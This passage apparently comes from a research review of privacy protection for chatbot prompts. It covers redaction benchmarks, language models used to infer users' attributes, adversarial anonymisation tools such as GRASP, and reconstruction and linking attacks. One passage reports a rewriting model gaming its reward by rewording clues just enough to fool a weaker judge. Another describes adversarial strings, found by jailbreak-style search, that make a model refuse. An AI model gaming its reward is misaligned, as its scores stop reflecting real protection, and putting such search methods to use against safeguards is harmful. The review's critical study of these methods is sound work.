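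|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, synthetic | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Customer support | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Financial documents | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Medical questions | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Legal questions | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all five tests. On the medical questions, its recall was 82% but its precision was only 32%, partly because that test counts only the details of the person asking, so masking a doctor's name counts as a mistake. GPT-4o's recall on the medical questions was 95%, but sending messages to a remote model for redaction would defeat the purpose. Microsoft also sells a detection service on its Azure cloud, which was the commercial tool in Staab and colleagues' Reddit experiment.

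Which tool finds the most personal details depends heavily on the test. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, set each tool to raise false alarms for a given category in no more than 0.1% of 100,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of chats with ChatGPT. On one set of synthetic texts, Privacy Filter then found 95% of phone numbers and NVIDIA's version of GLiNER found 81%. On another set, Privacy Filter found 87% and NVIDIA's model found 99%, but NVIDIA had trained its model on texts from that same collection.

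A detector's measured performance depends as much on how the test is labelled as on the texts in it. One widely used test labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. When Hsu and Berlin relabelled the test to require some supporting context, their own detector's recall on driving licence numbers rose from 31% to 91%, with no change to its output. The new labels favoured their detector, which they had trained on labels of the same kind, but the size of the jump shows that a recall figure means little unless the labelling rules are known.

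Tools score lower on harder tests. *REDACT* (2026) covers 25 languages and 51 types of personal detail. The best model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an F1 of 0.64 even with credit for partial matches, though newer models may do better. Rule-based tools did worst on the most sensitive details and on those not stated word for word in the text.

### Direct and indirect identifiers

Most of these tests treat a missed name and a missed nationality as equal errors. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) introduced separate scores for direct and indirect identifiers. A direct identifier, such as a full name or phone number, identifies one person by itself, while an indirect identifier, such as an employer or a city, does so only in combination with others. For example, gender, birth date and postal code together single out between 63% and 87% of the US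 population.

The benchmark consists of 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In each, annotators marked what a tool would have to mask to conceal one person's identity. A detail counts as protected only if the tool masks every mention of it, because a single unmasked mention is enough to reveal it.

Presidio's recall was 71% by the usual measure but 46% on direct identifiers, mainly because it missed every case number, which anyone can look up to find the applicant. A general entity recogniser found 94% of direct identifiers, but only because case numbers happened to fit its category for plain numbers, and more than half of what it masked did not need masking. A model that Pilán and colleagues trained on these court judgments masked all the direct identifiers and 92% of the indirect ones. It may not do as well on chatbot messages, which are very different from court judgments.

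The Leeds message has no direct identifiers. All its privacy risk comes from combinations of details, which a tool can't assess by checking each detail separately.

### Choosing what to hide by how details relate

PromptGraph (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tries to account for combinations of details. It runs on the user's device, splits the message into short passages and gives each one a privacy score, which is the higher of two numbers. The first comes from ordinary detection rules. The second is a small local model's estimate of how much less strongly the message points to a sensitive attribute when the passage is removed. "Ward" might score highly because removing it makes it harder to guess that the user is a nurse.

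PromptGraph also scores pairs. If hiding passage i makes passage j much harder to reconstruct, the two depend on each other, and hiding either may spoil the answer. The software looks for the set S of passages to hide that maximises

**(sum of P_i for the passages in S) − λ × (sum of I_ij for every pair that S breaks up)**

Here I_ij is the strength of the dependence between two passages, and λ sets how much weight the answer gets relative to privacy. In the Leeds message, "eat" and "night shifts" would probably depend on each other, which would count against hiding the shifts. PromptGraph adds one passage at a time until no addition improves the total. It restores a placeholder in the answer only if the placeholder matches the local table exactly and passes a consistency check.

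With Llama-3.1-8B as the chatbot, an attacker inferred the sensitive attribute 35% of the time after PromptGraph was applied, compared with 70% after pattern matching. Gu and colleagues give no base rate, so we can't calculate the remaining risk from these figures. After PromptGraph, the chatbot answered 25% of medical exam questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve with four options. They don't report how well it did on unprotected prompts.

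Two of the results also conflict. Dropping the pair scores more than halved accuracy on the medical questions. Setting λ to 0 cancels the pair scores, so it should have the same effect, but the paper reports almost the same accuracy at λ = 0 as at the usual 0.2. Scoring pairs is sensible, but this evidence doesn't establish that it works.

### Details that spread through an agent

Redacting a message once may not be enough when an agent handles it. Ma and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads an invoice, looks up company policy, saves a plan in its memory and files an expense claim. Each step can copy the supplier's address into another search query, memory entry or log. When their test agent ran without protection, 49% of personal details reached its search queries, 75% reached its tools and all reached its memory.

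BodhiPromptShield masks details before the first of these steps, so later copies contain only the replacements. On 300 synthetic documents, its best detector left 7% of identifiers exposed, compared with 52% for Presidio. On records of agents' tasks, where most identifiers were regular names and email addresses, it left 2% exposed and Presidio left 9%. The better detector also removed a fifth to a quarter of the harmless text.

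When the software restored the real values while the agent was still planning, 51% of the protected values were readable in the text it passed on, compared with 1.6% when the software waited until an authorised tool needed them. Waiting didn't make the agent measurably less helpful.

### Does redaction give a false sense of control?

Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, argue that redaction tools mislead their users. The risk depends on who receives the information and what the other words imply, so hiding more words may not make the user safer. Yet many tools let the user choose how much to hide, as if privacy could simply be traded against usefulness. Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 31 papers and 11 public tools. All 11 tools offered protection for general chatbot use, and more than half of the papers didn't discuss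 their limits. They warn that users who trust such a tool may share more than they would have without it.

That warning is a prediction about behaviour that the review doesn't test. The best argument for redaction is that it stops many names, numbers and passwords from leaking, and those can do serious harm without any inference. A thief who finds a password in a log can use it. Ma and colleagues found that placeholders cut the identifiers in an agent's final action by more than three-quarters. Even Ganesh and colleagues accept redaction for casual emails, provided users know its limits. Their criticism is strongest against tools advertised as doing more than removing identifiers.

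Recall can't settle the dispute because it doesn't measure whether someone could infer the hidden fact from the remaining words. A tool with perfect recall could still leave "band 6" and "ward" in the Leeds message. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) therefore scores masking and inference separately.

In a small test by Ma and colleagues, a person judged whether sensitive facts could still be inferred from protected text. The person judged that all of the facts could be inferred from unprotected text, 53% from text processed by Presidio, and 24% from text processed by the most aggressive detector. That detector also deleted about 40% of the harmless text. These percentages are rough because the test covered only 17 facts per method.

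In a larger test, a model had to choose the hidden value from four candidates of the same kind. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An attacker should score close to 100% on the raw text, where the value is plainly visible, so the residual inference risk is about 0.52 for details that the tool had successfully removed.

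## Testing rewritten text against a model that guesses personal attributes

Rewriting tools try to remove the clues that redaction leaves behind. To test them, researchers give the rewritten text to a language model, ask it to guess facts about the author, and count how often it is right. This attack comes from Staab and colleagues' Reddit study.

### How the guessing test works

Testers usually prompt the model to act as an expert investigator playing a guessing game. They have it reason step by step about one attribute, such as income, and then give its best guess or its top three. If the attribute has only a few possible values, the prompt lists them. Some testers also have the model rate its confidence from 0 to 1. A program, sometimes with help from a second model, then compares the guess with the correct label.

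What counts as right depends on the attribute. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, used these rules:

| Attribute | A guess is right if | Score for picking at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | it matches the label (2 categories) | 0.50 |
| Marital status | it matches the label (4 categories) | 0.25 |
| Income | it matches the label (5 categories) | 0.20 |
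| Education | it matches the label (6 categories) | 0.17 |
| Age | it is within five years | depends on the spread of ages |
| Occupation, location, birthplace | a language model judges it the same as the label (a near match earns half a mark) | close to 0 |

The real base rates are usually higher than those in the last column, because an attacker can always guess the most common category. If most authors in a test have middling incomes, an attacker can guess "medium" for everyone and be right most of the time without reading the text.

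### Invented authors with known attributes

Researchers can't easily share real posts with labelled attributes, because publishing them would expose the authors. Staab and colleagues kept their Reddit profiles private for this reason. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, built a public substitute called SynthPAI, in four steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each with an age, sex, income, location, birthplace, education, occupation and relationship status. It also described how such a person would probably write.
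2. Language models played these people in simulated Reddit threads. Their instructions were to write comments that strongly reflected the profile without stating the attributes.
3. GPT-4 marked which attributes a reader could infer from each comment. A person then checked every comment, corrected the marks and rated how hard each inference was.
4. The researchers combined the marks for each profile and kept those that agreed with it.

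The resulting dataset has 7,823 synthetic comments in 103 threads, with 1,110 verified labels for the profiles. When 40 people tried to tell the comments from real Reddit comments, they were right 51.9% of the time. GPT-4 inferred 76% of the labelled attributes, about ten percentage points less than on the real Reddit profiles, and the 18 models tested ranked in the same order as on real data. Microsoft's Azure redaction tool also failed as it had on real data, and GPT-4 could still infer about half of the locations from the redacted text.

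SynthPAI is therefore a reasonable way to compare attackers or defences, but it is less useful for estimating how exposed a chatbot user is. Half of its comments are 69 characters or shorter, and its simulated commenters are chatting with strangers, not asking for help with a problem. Real people also state their age or city outright, which the simulated commenters were told to avoid. None of the eight attributes is an illness, so SynthPAI would not test the most sensitive fact in the Leeds message.

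The labels also cover only what GPT-4 or the human reviewer noticed. If a stronger attacker inferred something that both had missed, it wouldn't count toward the attacker's score. Because a model wrote the comments from a profile, the clues may reflect stereotypes that other models share. This doesn't seem to have made the test too easy overall, since attackers did slightly worse on SynthPAI than on real profiles.

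### Adversarial anonymisation

In a paper published in 2025, Staab and colleagues turned the guessing test into a defence. Adversarial anonymisation runs in a loop:

1. An attacker model reads the text and guesses each attribute, giving its reasons and its confidence.
2. An anonymiser model receives the text and the guesses, and rewrites the passages that gave the attributes away. It may delete or generalise but not invent, so "my husband and I" can become "my partner and I" but not "my wife and I".
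3. A judge model compares the new text with the original. It scores readability, how much of the meaning survives, and whether the rewrite has added anything.
4. The new text goes back to the attacker, and the loop continues until the attacker can't infer anything more or the rounds run out.

The attacker might still guess from "night shifts" that the user works in a hospital, even after the anonymiser has removed "band 6" and "ward" from the Leeds message. Changing "night shifts" to "irregular hours" would weaken that clue, but it would also make the user's question less specific.

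The loop works best with highly capable models, and most of those run on a provider's computers. *Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this a privacy paradox, because users have to send a company their original text to protect it. Asking ChatGPT to clean up a message before sending it to ChatGPT would hide nothing from OpenAI. This problem doesn't arise when a company cleans its own logs, because it already has the originals.

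Moving the loop to the user's device is difficult. Duan and colleagues ran it on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that needs only about 4 GB of graphics memory when compressed. The model flagged clues that weren't there and deleted harmless text to remove them. The researchers then added an arbitrator, a step in which the same model rates each supposed clue and discards the weak ones. On 525 invented Reddit conversations, this raised utility from 0.73 to 0.88. The attacker's success rose only from 0.195 to 0.213, compared with 0.444 on the original text. Five human judges preferred the version with the arbitrator in 88% of comparisons.

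### Training a small model to do the whole job

Kim and colleagues' SEAL trains a small model on the work of a large one. GPT-4o ran the loop of guessing and rewriting only on invented comments, from 275 of the 300 SynthPAI profiles, and the researchers recorded every version of the text, guess and utility score. They then trained Llama 3 8B on these records in two stages. The model first learned to turn a text into a later version that leaked less and was at least as useful, to guess attributes, and to judge rewrites. It then learned to prefer the better of two rewrites. The finished model does all three tasks by itself on the user's device, so the text never leaves it.

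One example is a software developer's remark, "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" The Azure tool found nothing to remove. A general paraphrasing program changed "code" to "program", which still hints at the developer's occupation. SEAL's version, "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!", removes that clue but also loses most of the joke.

SEAL learns only from rewrites that GPT-4o has already produced. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, replaced its second stage with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. They kept a frozen copy of the model from the first stage to act as attacker and judge. For each comment, the model being trained writes eight versions and the frozen copy scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to write versions like those that scored above the group's average.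 The reward is:

**privacy = 0.7 × (1 − share of attributes guessed confidently) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence of those guesses)**

**reward = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × utility**

A version gets −1 instead if its utility is below 0.55 or its length is less than half or more than twice the original's. Without the length rule, the model produced nearly empty texts, which leak nothing.

Suppose a comment has three attributes to hide, the frozen copy guesses one of them with confidence 0.6, and utility is 0.8. Privacy is then 0.59 and the reward is 0.61. Another version that lowers the confidence to 0.4 gets a reward of 0.66, although the same attribute is still exposed. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh removed the confidence term, which gives this partial credit, the model stopped hiding anything, and the attacker did as well as on the original text.

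The formula also provides little reward for preserving meaning once a rewrite meets the required minimum. Letting utility fall from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces the reward by only 0.02, less than half of the increase from lowering the attacker's confidence from 0.6 to 0.4.

### How well GRASP hides attributes

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tested GRASP on 723 comments from the 25 SynthPAI profiles they had kept out of training. They also used a harder set of 500 longer texts that Kim and colleagues had made from the same profiles. In these texts, the clues run through a story instead of being limited to a few replaceable words. GLM-5, a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was both attacker and judge.

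| Text | Attacker accuracy, main set | Utility, main set | Attacker accuracy, hard set | Utility, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.620 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| Azure redaction | 0.610 | 0.951 | 0.734 | 0.916 |
| Best cloud anonymiser (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.365 | 0.880 | 0.454 | 0.879 |
| SEAL, most private round | 0.244 | 0.698 | 0.369 | 0.727 |
| GRASP, best balance | 0.260 | 0.815 | 0.379 | 0.780 |
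| GRASP, most private round | 0.195 | 0.683 | 0.332 | 0.706 |

Redaction did little to stop the attacking model from guessing personal attributes. GRASP did far better, and at its most private setting it outperformed the best cloud model on both datasets while running on the user's own machine.

It lost much of the meaning in doing so. The utility of 0.683 is an average of three scores: 0.982 for readability, 0.646 for not making things up, and only 0.421 for preserving the meaning. One test comment, by an author with a low income, was "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days". By the fifth round, GRASP had changed it to "It can be expensive to find a place to live." The new sentence is readable but no longer says anything about the author, so it would be useless as a question to a chatbot about budgeting.

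Claude preserved more of the meaning, but also more of the clues. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh score each method by subtracting its relative loss of utility from its relative gain in privacy. On the main set, GRASP's best score is 0.396 and Claude's is 0.292. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.301, slightly above GRASP's 0.294. So GRASP's advantage on difficult text is that it runs locally and can increase privacy further, not that it offers a better trade-off between privacy and meaning.

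This method is also slow. A rewrite takes 0.64 seconds on a single graphics processor, but a full round, including the attacker's guesses, takes 13.8 seconds, so five rounds take more than a minute.

The averages hide large differences between attributes:

| Attribute | Main set, original | Main set, GRASP at its most private | Hard set, original | Hard set, GRASP at its most private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
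| Age | 0.762 | 0.300 | 0.912 | 0.534 |
| Education | 0.645 | 0.203 | 0.834 | 0.417 |
| Gender | 0.883 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Income | 0.561 | 0.536 | 0.520 | 0.457 |
| Location | 0.470 | 0.050 | 0.891 | 0.209 |
| Marital status | 0.635 | 0.182 | 0.907 | 0.527 |
| Occupation | 0.578 | 0.083 | 0.624 | 0.117 |
| Birthplace | 0.321 | 0.500 | 0.908 | 0.120 |

GRASP hides occupation and location well but hardly protects income, perhaps because people give clues to it throughout what they say about how they live.

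Birthplace appears to become easier to guess on the main set after rewriting, with the score rising from 0.321 to 0.500. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh don't give the number of cases, but the scores suggest it was tiny. GRASP's birthplace scores over five rounds were 0.375, 0.500, 0.125, 0.500 and 0.500, all multiples of one eighth. Such scores could come from four, eight or twelve comments if near matches earned half a mark. The original text's score of 0.321 fits fourteen comments, but GRASP's scores don't, so the two figures may not cover the same cases. One or two guesses could account for the whole rise, so the steep fall on the hard set is better evidence.

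### Disguising a clue instead of removing it

GRASP's reward penalises every confident guess, including wrong ones. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh also tried penalising only correct guesses, but report that the model then learned to keep the revealing detail and reword it just enough that the frozen copy no longer guessed correctly. GLM-5, a much stronger attacker, could still work out the answer.

Suppose a model being trained to hide personal attributes changes a nurse's "on the ward" to "on the floor". A small model might guess that the author works in a shop, while a larger one recognises hospital slang. The rewriting model would then get full reward even though the larger model could still infer the occupation. If any confident guess lowers the reward, right or wrong, the rewriting model has to remove the clue.

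The reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh compare an attacker accuracy of 0.430 on the hard set under the simpler reward with 0.377 under GRASP's, but the first figure comes from the second round of rewriting and the second from the third. Lower accuracy means better privacy, and when the same rounds are compared, the simpler reward did very slightly better in the second (0.430 against 0.436) and worse in the third (0.395 against 0.377), where the gap on the main set was just as small. They don't report repeated training runs, so differences of this size could be chance.

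### Should the attacker be unsure or wrong?

When the attacking model scores low in the guessing test, its guesses may be uncertain or confidently wrong. *Sanitization or Deception?*, by Paudel, Mandal and colleagues, argues that only uncertainty counts as privacy. In one example, a rewriting model replaces a man's male emoji with a female one. The rewriting tool scores well because the attacker's guess is now wrong, but the attacker's confidence is as high as before. In another, a user announces the birth of a first child, which suggests an age of 25 to 30. Omitting the word "first" widens the plausible range to 25 to 40, while mentioning a college exam instead of the birth would point firmly to an age of about 21.

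Paudel and colleagues measure accuracy and confidence separately, each against what the attacker would expect from the topic alone:

**leakage = log₂(accuracy ÷ confidence from the topic alone)**

**confidence boost = log₂(average confidence ÷ confidence from the topic alone)**

They calculate both for each topic and take the average. A value of 0 means that the text adds nothing to the topic, and 1 means that it doubles the figure. They had three models rewrite SynthPAI comments, first to hide an attribute and then to mislead the attacker about it. These are the results for gender when GPT-4.1 did the rewriting and Llama 3.3 70B was the attacker:

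| Text | Leakage | Confidence boost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Rewritten to hide gender | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Rewritten to mislead | −1.71 | 0.19 |

The honest rewrite left the attacker with no useful information and correspondingly low confidence. The attacker usually guessed wrong after the misleading rewrite, so a comparison based only on accuracy would favor that version, but the attacker was still nearly as confident as before.

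The confidence figures are the attacker's own estimates, which may not be reliable. Paudel and colleagues also overstate one result by treating the lack of a statistically significant fall in confidence after misleading rewrites as evidence that confidence rose. For two of the three models, the results do support the narrower finding that rewriting can greatly reduce accuracy while barely reducing confidence.

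In GRASP's gender results on the main set, the attacker was right 25% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If the rewrites systematically pointed to the wrong gender, they would be deceptive and would also protect users poorly, because an attacker who noticed could reverse every guess and be right 75% of the time.

But the attacker may have declined to guess on some comments. If it answered "unknown" for half of them and got half of the rest right, it would also score 25%. Under Kim and colleagues' rules an "unknown" earns nothing, because it doesn't match the label. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh don't say how they scored such answers, so we can't tell from the published figure whether the attacker guessed wrong or declined to guess. The number of comments is also uncertain. GRASP's two published gender scores on this set, 0.417 and 0.250, fit as few as 12 comments or as many as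 60. Random guessing would get 3 or fewer out of 12 right about 7% of the time, but it would almost never get 15 or fewer out of 60. On the hard set the attacker scored 50%, which is the score expected from random guessing.

IncogniText, which Ahmed Frikha and colleagues proposed in 2024, chooses a false value for the attribute and has a model rewrite the text to suggest that value. In Duan and colleagues' tests on the 525 invented conversations, it cut the attacker's success from 0.444 to 0.123, the lowest of any method they tried. But about 65% of the rewrites contained invented information, and utility was 0.63, compared with 0.88 for Duan and colleagues' own method.

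One argument for planting false clues is that they hide the true attribute, and an attacker who is sure of an answer has no reason to keep looking. Paudel and colleagues reply that people act on wrong profiles too, for instance when they screen job applicants or recommend health services. False clues would also mislead the chatbot, which might tailor its advice to the wrong attribute or save the false fact in its memory.

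The protection a false clue gives also depends on how the tool chooses it. If a tool always plants the opposite gender, anyone who knows this can reverse the model's guess to get the true one. If it picks a gender at random, regardless of the true one, and removes the original clues, knowing the method doesn't help. With occupations, there are so many possibilities that knowing the planted one is false rules out very little. For messages to a chatbot, making the attacker uncertain still seems better than misleading them, because it doesn't depend on the attacker not knowing the method and doesn't put false facts into the question.

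### Making the attacker decline

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE-RPS, a system that rewrites text and also tries to stop the attacking model from answering at all.

TRACE, the rewriting part, is a version of adversarial anonymisation that gives the anonymiser more specific guidance. It prompts a small model about an attribute and selects the 10 or 30 words that received the most attention in that model. It gives the anonymiser these words and a step-by-step account of how the attacker reached its guess. On SynthPAI, with GPT-4o as both anonymiser and attacker, the attacker's accuracy was 71% on the original text, 42% after ordinary adversarial anonymisation and 34% after TRACE. On an older set of invented comments, TRACE did no better than the ordinary method.

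RPS adds a string of near-gibberish to the user's text without changing the user's own words. To find the string, a program makes up to 10,000 random changes to it and keeps those that make the target model more likely to begin its reply with "I" and continue with "cannot" or "apologize". Hackers use similar searches to make models answer questions they should refuse. For models that tend to answer anyway, a variant uses deception instead, searching for a string that produces a specific wrong guess.

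Against Llama 3.1 8B, the string cut accuracy from 57% to zero. Zero overstates the protection, because an attacker can still guess at random when the model refuses. Yan and colleagues therefore also count each refusal as a random guess, which gives 13.5%. They then tested attackers who suspected a trick and used GPT-4o to remove any odd-looking text first, which brought accuracy back up to 33.9%. With 13.5% as the base rate, the residual inference risk is about 0.47, meaning that this simple cleaning step restored almost half of the attacker's advantage over random guessing. For Llama 2 7B, an even simpler step, cutting characters off the end of the text, raised accuracy from 2% to 27%.

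More seriously, the string leaves every clue in the text, where a person or a model unaffected by the string can still read it. Finding the string also requires the target model's internal word probabilities, so Yan and colleagues couldn't tune it for GPT-4o or Gemini. A string tuned on three Llama models did work on two others from the same family, but a chatbot provider can use any model. Yan and colleagues tested the string on forum comments and didn't test whether a chatbot would still answer a user's question with such a string attached.

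### What a sound test reports

A sound test reports a base rate for each attribute, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer in the test set. GRASP's overall figure of 0.195 mixes gender, where a blind guess is right about half the time, with occupation, where it almost never is. Without separate base rates, readers can't tell how much of the 0.195 comes from reading the text. The test should also require the attacker to choose an answer every time and record its confidence separately, so that an answer of "unknown" isn't counted as a failed attack.

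The attacker used for testing should be stronger than the one the tool trained against. GRASP's evaluation does this well. The tool trained against an 8-billion-parameter model, and Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tested it with GLM-5, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. In the fourth round on the main set, the three attackers' accuracies were 0.195, 0.227 and 0.198. Their utility scores, which rate the quality of the rewrites, varied much more, at 0.683, 0.733 and 0.564, so a utility score from a single judge deserves some suspicion.

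None of those attackers was told that GRASP had rewritten the text. A provider or a buyer of logs could run GRASP on thousands of sample comments and learn how it tends to change each kind of clue. Yan and colleagues tested a more limited version of this with suspicious attackers, and their result changed from complete to partial protection.

Tests should also report results per person, not just per comment. The SEAL and GRASP tests protect and attack each comment separately, while Yukhymenko and colleagues' attackers read all of a profile's comments, about 26 on average. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of inferring a person's location from each comment that hints at it, twenty such comments give a 64% chance of at least one correct guess. The attacker would still have to recognise which guess was right, but reading the comments together would help.

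The 723 comments in GRASP's main test come from only 25 invented people, and Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh don't report how results varied among them. An average accuracy of 0.2 could mean that everyone faces a one-in-five risk, or that the attacker is always right about five people and always wrong about the rest. In the second case, the tool would have failed to protect those five, who might have unusual jobs or distinctive ways of writing. Under the draft European guidelines on anonymisation, an attack can count even if it works on only one person, so a test should report accuracy for the worst-protected people as well as the average.

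## Attempts to reconstruct protected text and link it to people

Reconstruction attacks try to recover the words that the protection replaced, while linking attacks try to find a known person's record in a protected collection. Both go further than guessing a user's job from a protected message, which doesn't reveal the original text and may not reveal who wrote it. In a linking attack, a colleague who knows that a 34-year-old nurse in Leeds often works nights might find the matching chat log and learn from it that the nurse has diabetes.

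### Recovering randomised words

SanText, CusText and similar methods choose a random replacement for each word without regard to the rest of the sentence. If one changes "type 1 diabetes" to "type 1 asthma", a reader who knows that asthma has no type 1 can tell which word is false and what it probably was. Randomising the neighbouring words too makes this harder, but at privacy budgets that leave the text useful, many of them stay the same or change to something related. Meisenbacher and colleagues call this problem contextual vulnerability.

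An attacker can recover many words even without the context, as Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*. For each word x that could have become the visible word y, their attacker calculates

**score of x = Pr[M(x) = y] × Pr[x]**

and picks the word with the highest score. The first factor is the chance that the software turns x into y, which the attacker can work out because the method is public. The second is how common x is in texts of this kind, which the attacker estimates from 1,000 similar sentences. Suppose a protected message mentions Bradford, and only "Leeds" and "Halifax" could have become "Bradford", with chances of 10% and 20%. If people mention Leeds six times as often as Halifax, "Leeds" is three times as likely to be the original.

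A slower version of the attack keeps the ten best candidates and uses a small language model to choose the one that fits the surrounding words. It recovered about 50% of the sensitive words in film reviews protected by CusText+, a variant of CusText, at ε = 4, which was 46% more than an older attack. CusText+ chooses each replacement from a list of 20, so a random guess would be right about 5% of the time. The simple version did almost as well when it had a larger sample of similar sentences, so context contributed little here. Context mattered more against SanText+ at ε = 2, where it raised the estimated upper limit on the attacker's success by 30%.

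The simple attack on SanText+ recovered 18% of sensitive words at a privacy budget of ε = 2 and 84% at ε = 3.2. SanText+ probably never changed some of those words, since at large budgets it often returns the original word and the attacker's best guess is that it did. The attack also needs suitable sample sentences. When Tong and colleagues trained it on film reviews and tested it on factual questions, it did only about as well as older attacks.

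### Using a language model to undo the noise

Tong and colleagues gave every word the same privacy budget (ε), so long texts had a weaker overall guarantee than short ones. Meisenbacher and colleagues instead fixed the total for each document. Their Yelp reviews averaged about 209 words, so the setting based on ε = 1 per word gave every review a total of 208. A 100-word review could use about 2 per word, and a 400-word review about 0.5.

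The researchers tested SanText+, calibrated perturbation and two related methods. One, the Mahalanobis method, measures distances between words differently. The other, 1-Diffractor, arranges the words along a line and moves each one a random distance along it. They used Yelp reviews by ten authors, 709 posts from a mental-health forum and 12,283 emails by employees of the energy company Enron. To undo the noise, they showed a language model three pairs of noised and original texts and asked it to restore the other texts.

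They then compared each text's meaning with the original's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and trained a classifier to name the author. These are the results for Yelp at a total budget of 208, with GPT-4o mini restoring the text and an attacker who had trained on protected reviews:

| Method | Similarity, noised | Similarity, restored | Author named, noised | Author named, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
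| SanText+ | 0.42 | 0.62 | 83% | 69% |
| Calibrated perturbation | 0.17 | 0.24 | 74% | 26% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.17 | 0.24 | 73% | 26% |
| 1-Diffractor | 0.86 | 0.88 | 92% | 88% |

The language model recovered some of the meaning and also made the authors harder to identify. For calibrated perturbation, the residual inference risk fell from about 0.72 to about 0.10. For comparison, the classifier identified 95% of authors from the original reviews, and always naming the most frequent author would be right about 17% of the time. The risk probably fell because the model's own style covers up traces of the author's. The model also changes the length of the text, whereas word-for-word replacement reveals the original length.

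The user benefits only if this happens before the text leaves the device. An attacker who receives the noised text can restore it or leave it alone, whichever works better. On the Enron emails, an attacker trained only on unprotected emails correctly attributed 13% of the emails protected by 1-Diffractor at ε = 1 per word. After GPT-4o mini restored the protected emails, the same attacker correctly attributed 32%, close to the 38% for unprotected emails.

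The forum posts are no use for testing whether the methods hide authors, because even on the original posts the classifier did no better than always naming the most frequent author. They do show that reconstruction can make text more similar to the original without recovering its content. Llama 3.3 raised the similarity of posts protected by calibrated perturbation to their originals from 0.08 to 0.41. But when the researchers ranked all the protected posts by closeness to each original, the matching post was about 41% of the way down the list both before and after reconstruction. The model had apparently written plausible forum posts without recovering the originals' content. GPT-4o mini did recover content from posts protected by SanText+, moving the matching post from 7.5% of the way down the list to 1.8%.

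The more readable text was not always more useful. A program that sorted the forum posts into four groups, such as depression and anxiety, was right 65% of the time on SanText+'s output but 52% of the time after GPT-4o mini restored it. With a strict privacy budget, the model sometimes invented nearly everything. It restored an Enron email about weekend plans around a birthday as a fluent passage about Collingwood fans, the Celtics and a prosciutto party.

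### Why reconstruction doesn't disprove the guarantee

The theorem only limits how much an attacker can learn, so a reconstruction can succeed without violating it. At ε = 4, the attacker's odds can grow by a factor of about 55. If the attacker is choosing among 20 equally likely words, the odds of a correct guess can rise from 1:19 to 55:19, which means being right up to 74% of the time. The 50% that Tong and colleagues achieved against CusText+ is well below that limit. For a whole Yelp review with a privacy budget of 208, the factor is about 10^90, too large to provide any practical protection.

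At the same privacy budget (ε), some methods leak far more than others. In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) ran six rewriting methods on a comment in which the writer asked a website not to share their name or email address. At ε = 1,000, DP-Prompt returned the comment almost word for word, while an older method called ADePT returned nonsense beginning "sues run barcelona". The researchers therefore measure leakage directly, by testing whether a language model can pick the true source of each rewritten text from a set of candidates.

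The method in *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) relies on the remote model to restore the ordinary words in a noised prompt but fail to restore the sensitive ones. In tests with two language models, the recovery rate for sensitive words stayed close to the theoretical baseline, while ordinary words were recovered noticeably more often, especially at ε between 4 and 10. Asking GPT-4o mini for a second attempt recovered few additional sensitive words.

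### Finding a known person's record

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested linking on patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on summaries of WildChat conversations. Their attack has four steps:

1. A language model splits each original record into single claims, such as "the patient is 34" or "the patient works nights".
2. The attacker receives three of these claims, chosen at random and paraphrased, to imitate what an acquaintance might know.
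3. A search program that compares meanings looks for each claim in the protected records. The record with the most matches wins.
4. A language model compares the winning record with the original and scores how much of the original's information it reveals, giving partial credit for partial matches.

After Microsoft's Azure tool redacted the MedQA records, 74% of the information in them could still be inferred, although 99% of the identifiers were gone according to Azure's own detector. The search program picked the right record 79% of the time, compared with 92% without protection.

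The table gives the results for both collections. "Exam score" is how often a model answered the medical question correctly using the protected description. "Topic score" compares the mix of conversation topics with the original mix, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than an even spread across all topics.

| Protection | MedQA: inferable | MedQA: exam score | WildChat: inferable | WildChat: topic score |
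|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 69% | 85% | 0.92 |
| Azure redaction | 74% | 67% | 74% | 0.96 |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 47% | 62% | 54% | 0.92 |
| Synthetic text without DP | 48% | 61% | 17% | 0.63 |
| Synthetic text, ε = 1,024 | 10% | 42% | 12% | 0.45 |
| Synthetic text, ε = 3 | 8% | 41% | 12% | −0.46 |

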